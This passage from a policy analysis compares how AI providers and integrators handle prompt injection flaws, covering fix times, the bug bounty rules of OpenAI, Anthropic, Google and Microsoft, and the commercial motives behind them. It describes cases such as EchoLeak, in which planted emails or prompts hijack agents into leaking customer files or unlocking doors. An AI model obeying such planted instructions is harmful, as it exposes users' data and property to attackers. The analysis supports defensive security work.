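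Fix times for ordinary software offer a rough comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, reports that Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws found by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days. Salesforce and Cursor were about as fast as the Chrome team, while Microsoft took about as long as the Zero Day Initiative allows.

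These numbers do not show that integrators care more. EchoLeak passed through several Microsoft products, and a hasty change could have broken any of them, whereas Cursor could fix its flaw by asking for one more approval. The integrators also had their own reputations to protect. Salesforce sells Agentforce under its own brand, so a customer whose sales records leaked would blame Salesforce before the company that trained the model.

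In the Salesforce, Cursor and Cline cases, where a provider's model was hijacked inside another company's product, the integrator fixed the flaw and no provider announced a fix. The providers may have added the attacks to their training data without saying so, since Google and OpenAI both train their models against large numbers of generated attacks. Any benefit would have come with a later model, too late for an integrator that had to act that week.

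The sample is also far from random. Researchers tend to test well-known products and publish attacks that worked. A vendor leaves no record if it quickly and quietly fixes a flaw, or if it ignores a researcher who then gives up. Eight cases chosen this way can show that a particular response happens, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

### What the bug bounties reward

A company's bug bounty rules show which flaws it most wants to hear about. All four companies below pay for some prompt injection reports, mostly those about harm to users of their own products.

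| Company | Which injection reports qualify | What it pays | Flaws in integrators' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted text hijacks an OpenAI agent at least half the time and causes harm or a leak | Up to $7,500 in the safety programme; more for a conventional security flaw | Not listed, though some connector flaws count |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, but not in model responses | $100 if the result is new documentation | Not listed; $100 if a third party makes the fix |
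| Google | Harmful actions or data theft through Google's AI products | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Testing them is not authorised |
| Microsoft | Attacks that affect someone other than the attacker | $250 to $30,000 across all flaws | User-created applications excluded |

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety programme in March for problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities. For a prompt injection report to qualify, the attacker's text must "reliably" hijack a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser, at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks do not qualify. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top payment of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommended fixes. The programme also accepts flaws in connectors that could cause material harm.

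OpenAI's 50% reproducibility rule excludes attacks that would worry any integrator. If a planted email works one time in ten, an attacker who sends 20 has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since its engineers cannot easily study or fix a flaw they can rarely reproduce. But model behaviour is variable by nature, so a threshold that suits ordinary software leaves out much of the risk.

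OpenAI pays far more through its separate security programme. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November a critical flaw in a core product, including the API platform, can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes. A researcher whose injection exposed a conventional flaw, such as a leak of one customer's data to another, would therefore have reason to present it as a security problem.

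Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty rules exclude model responses, including jailbreaks and harmful content, and give a separate email address for reporting them. The rules do not mention prompt injection by name. An attack that makes Claude misuse a tool could count as a flaw in Anthropic's code or as a bad response, and Anthropic decides which. Anthropic treats flaws in its GitHub tools as "non-core" unless they affect something more important. If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers the result the user's responsibility.

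Google pays bounties for the harmful effects of an injection. When it launched its AI bounty in October 2025, its examples included a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The second closely resembles what happened to the invented email assistant. If that assistant had been Google's own, the finder could have earned thousands of dollars. But in early 2025, Google's general bounty rules did not authorise anyone to test Google Cloud customers' applications. Customers can authorise such tests themselves, which is sensible because few companies would want strangers attacking their products with only Google's permission.

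Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot. In its severity guide, Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data without a click and as important if the victim has to click something. If the injection only alters the model's answer, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. The guide classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", which normally earns a researcher at most $8,000. A prompt injection that leaked data might instead qualify as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. A critical code injection flaw, which lets an attacker run their own code, can earn $30,000.

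Microsoft's business assistant, where Aim found EchoLeak, had its own bounty for only a month in early 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a Microsoft hacking event. The bounty excluded insecure agents built by users and flaws that Microsoft would address by changing its documentation. Microsoft's general policy now extends to products without a bounty of their own, as ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* explains, so a researcher who found a similar flaw today might still be paid.

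### A flaw that falls between the programmes

Suppose a researcher discovers that an oddly worded email makes an integrator's assistant send out customer files because of how the model handles the wording. OpenAI's safety programme covers hijacked OpenAI agents, although OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case. Anthropic excludes model responses from its programme. Google does not authorise the test, and Microsoft excludes user-created applications and refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The researcher could still report the flaw to the provider without being paid, but only the integrator has an obvious reason to pay.

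Many integrators are poorly prepared to receive a report of an injection flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The companies that explained which AI flaws they wanted to hear about were typically model providers. Those that accepted reports but did not mention AI typically made generative AI applications, as most integrators do.

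Integrators may be slower to respond than the public record suggests. Salesforce and Cursor responded quickly once a report reached somebody who could act on it, but Khan's reports to Cline went unanswered for more than five weeks. The least responsive companies may be missing from the record because researchers never found anyone to tell.

A vendor may offer a low bounty or set a narrow rule for reasons other than indifference. AI has made it easy to produce plausible but worthless reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after receiving many of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty for the same reason (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Requiring reporters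 to show real harm and reproduce the attack helps a security team find the reports that deserve its time.

Still, AI flaws have been a small part of what these programmes pay for. Researchers earned a little over $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products between 2023 and October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google paid $11.8 million in bounties overall in a single year. The AI total was lower partly because the AI products were newer and had fewer users for much of that time.

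### Reputation, sales and other motives

Providers rarely explain in detail why they spend money on defences. When OpenAI raised its bounties in March 2025, it wrote in *Security on the path to AGI* that outside research "helps us protect users and maintain trust in our systems". When it announced in November 2026 that it would bring in the security firm Cathedral to attack its defences, it again said the aim was to protect its own platforms. Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show whether duty or commercial interest mattered more, because maintaining trust serves both.

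OpenAI was more specific in December 2025, when it described its efforts to protect its Atlas browser from prompt injection. It said it wanted people eventually to trust an agent with their browser as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. To reach that goal, OpenAI has to reduce injection whether or not a contract makes it pay for losses, because few people will give an agent access to their email and bank accounts if it follows instructions from strangers.

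The bounty rules are fairly consistent with concern for sales. OpenAI's safety programme is aimed at the agents it sells, including its browser and its coding tool, and Google pays the most for flaws in its most important products. But any sensible security team would also start with the products that have the most users and the widest access, so the rules don't show whether the companies are acting out of concern for sales or for people.

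Business customers probably add to the pressure. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and corporate buyers would ask about a theft of company files that required no mistake by any employee. Microsoft has not said that sales affected its handling of EchoLeak. The company took four months to fix the flaw, which suggests that the pressure was moderate or the repair was difficult.

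Publicity clearly prompted Cline to do in an hour what it had not done in 39 days. The threat of publicity can also encourage silence, because a vendor that fixes a flaw without an advisory avoids bad headlines. Anthropic's bounty rules ask researchers not to disclose a flaw until they have the company's written confirmation. Giving a vendor time to protect its users is normal and usually wise. But if no advisory follows, customers cannot consider the flaw when they choose a provider, and the vendor's reputation does not suffer.

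Regulation can explain little of how companies responded to injection flaws in 2025. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the EU's AI Act imposed any cybersecurity duty on model providers, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty did not begin until September 2026. Data protection law already applied and may have mattered, especially for products that handle customers' email. Lawsuits by state attorneys general came even later.

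Whether any of these motives helps an integrator depends on where the provider makes the improvement. Microsoft's new link filters protect Copilot users, but developers at another company who built an email assistant on the same model would have to read about EchoLeak and write their own filters. If a provider instead trains its model to resist injection so that it can sell a browser agent, the email assistant also benefits, provided that the API offers the same model.
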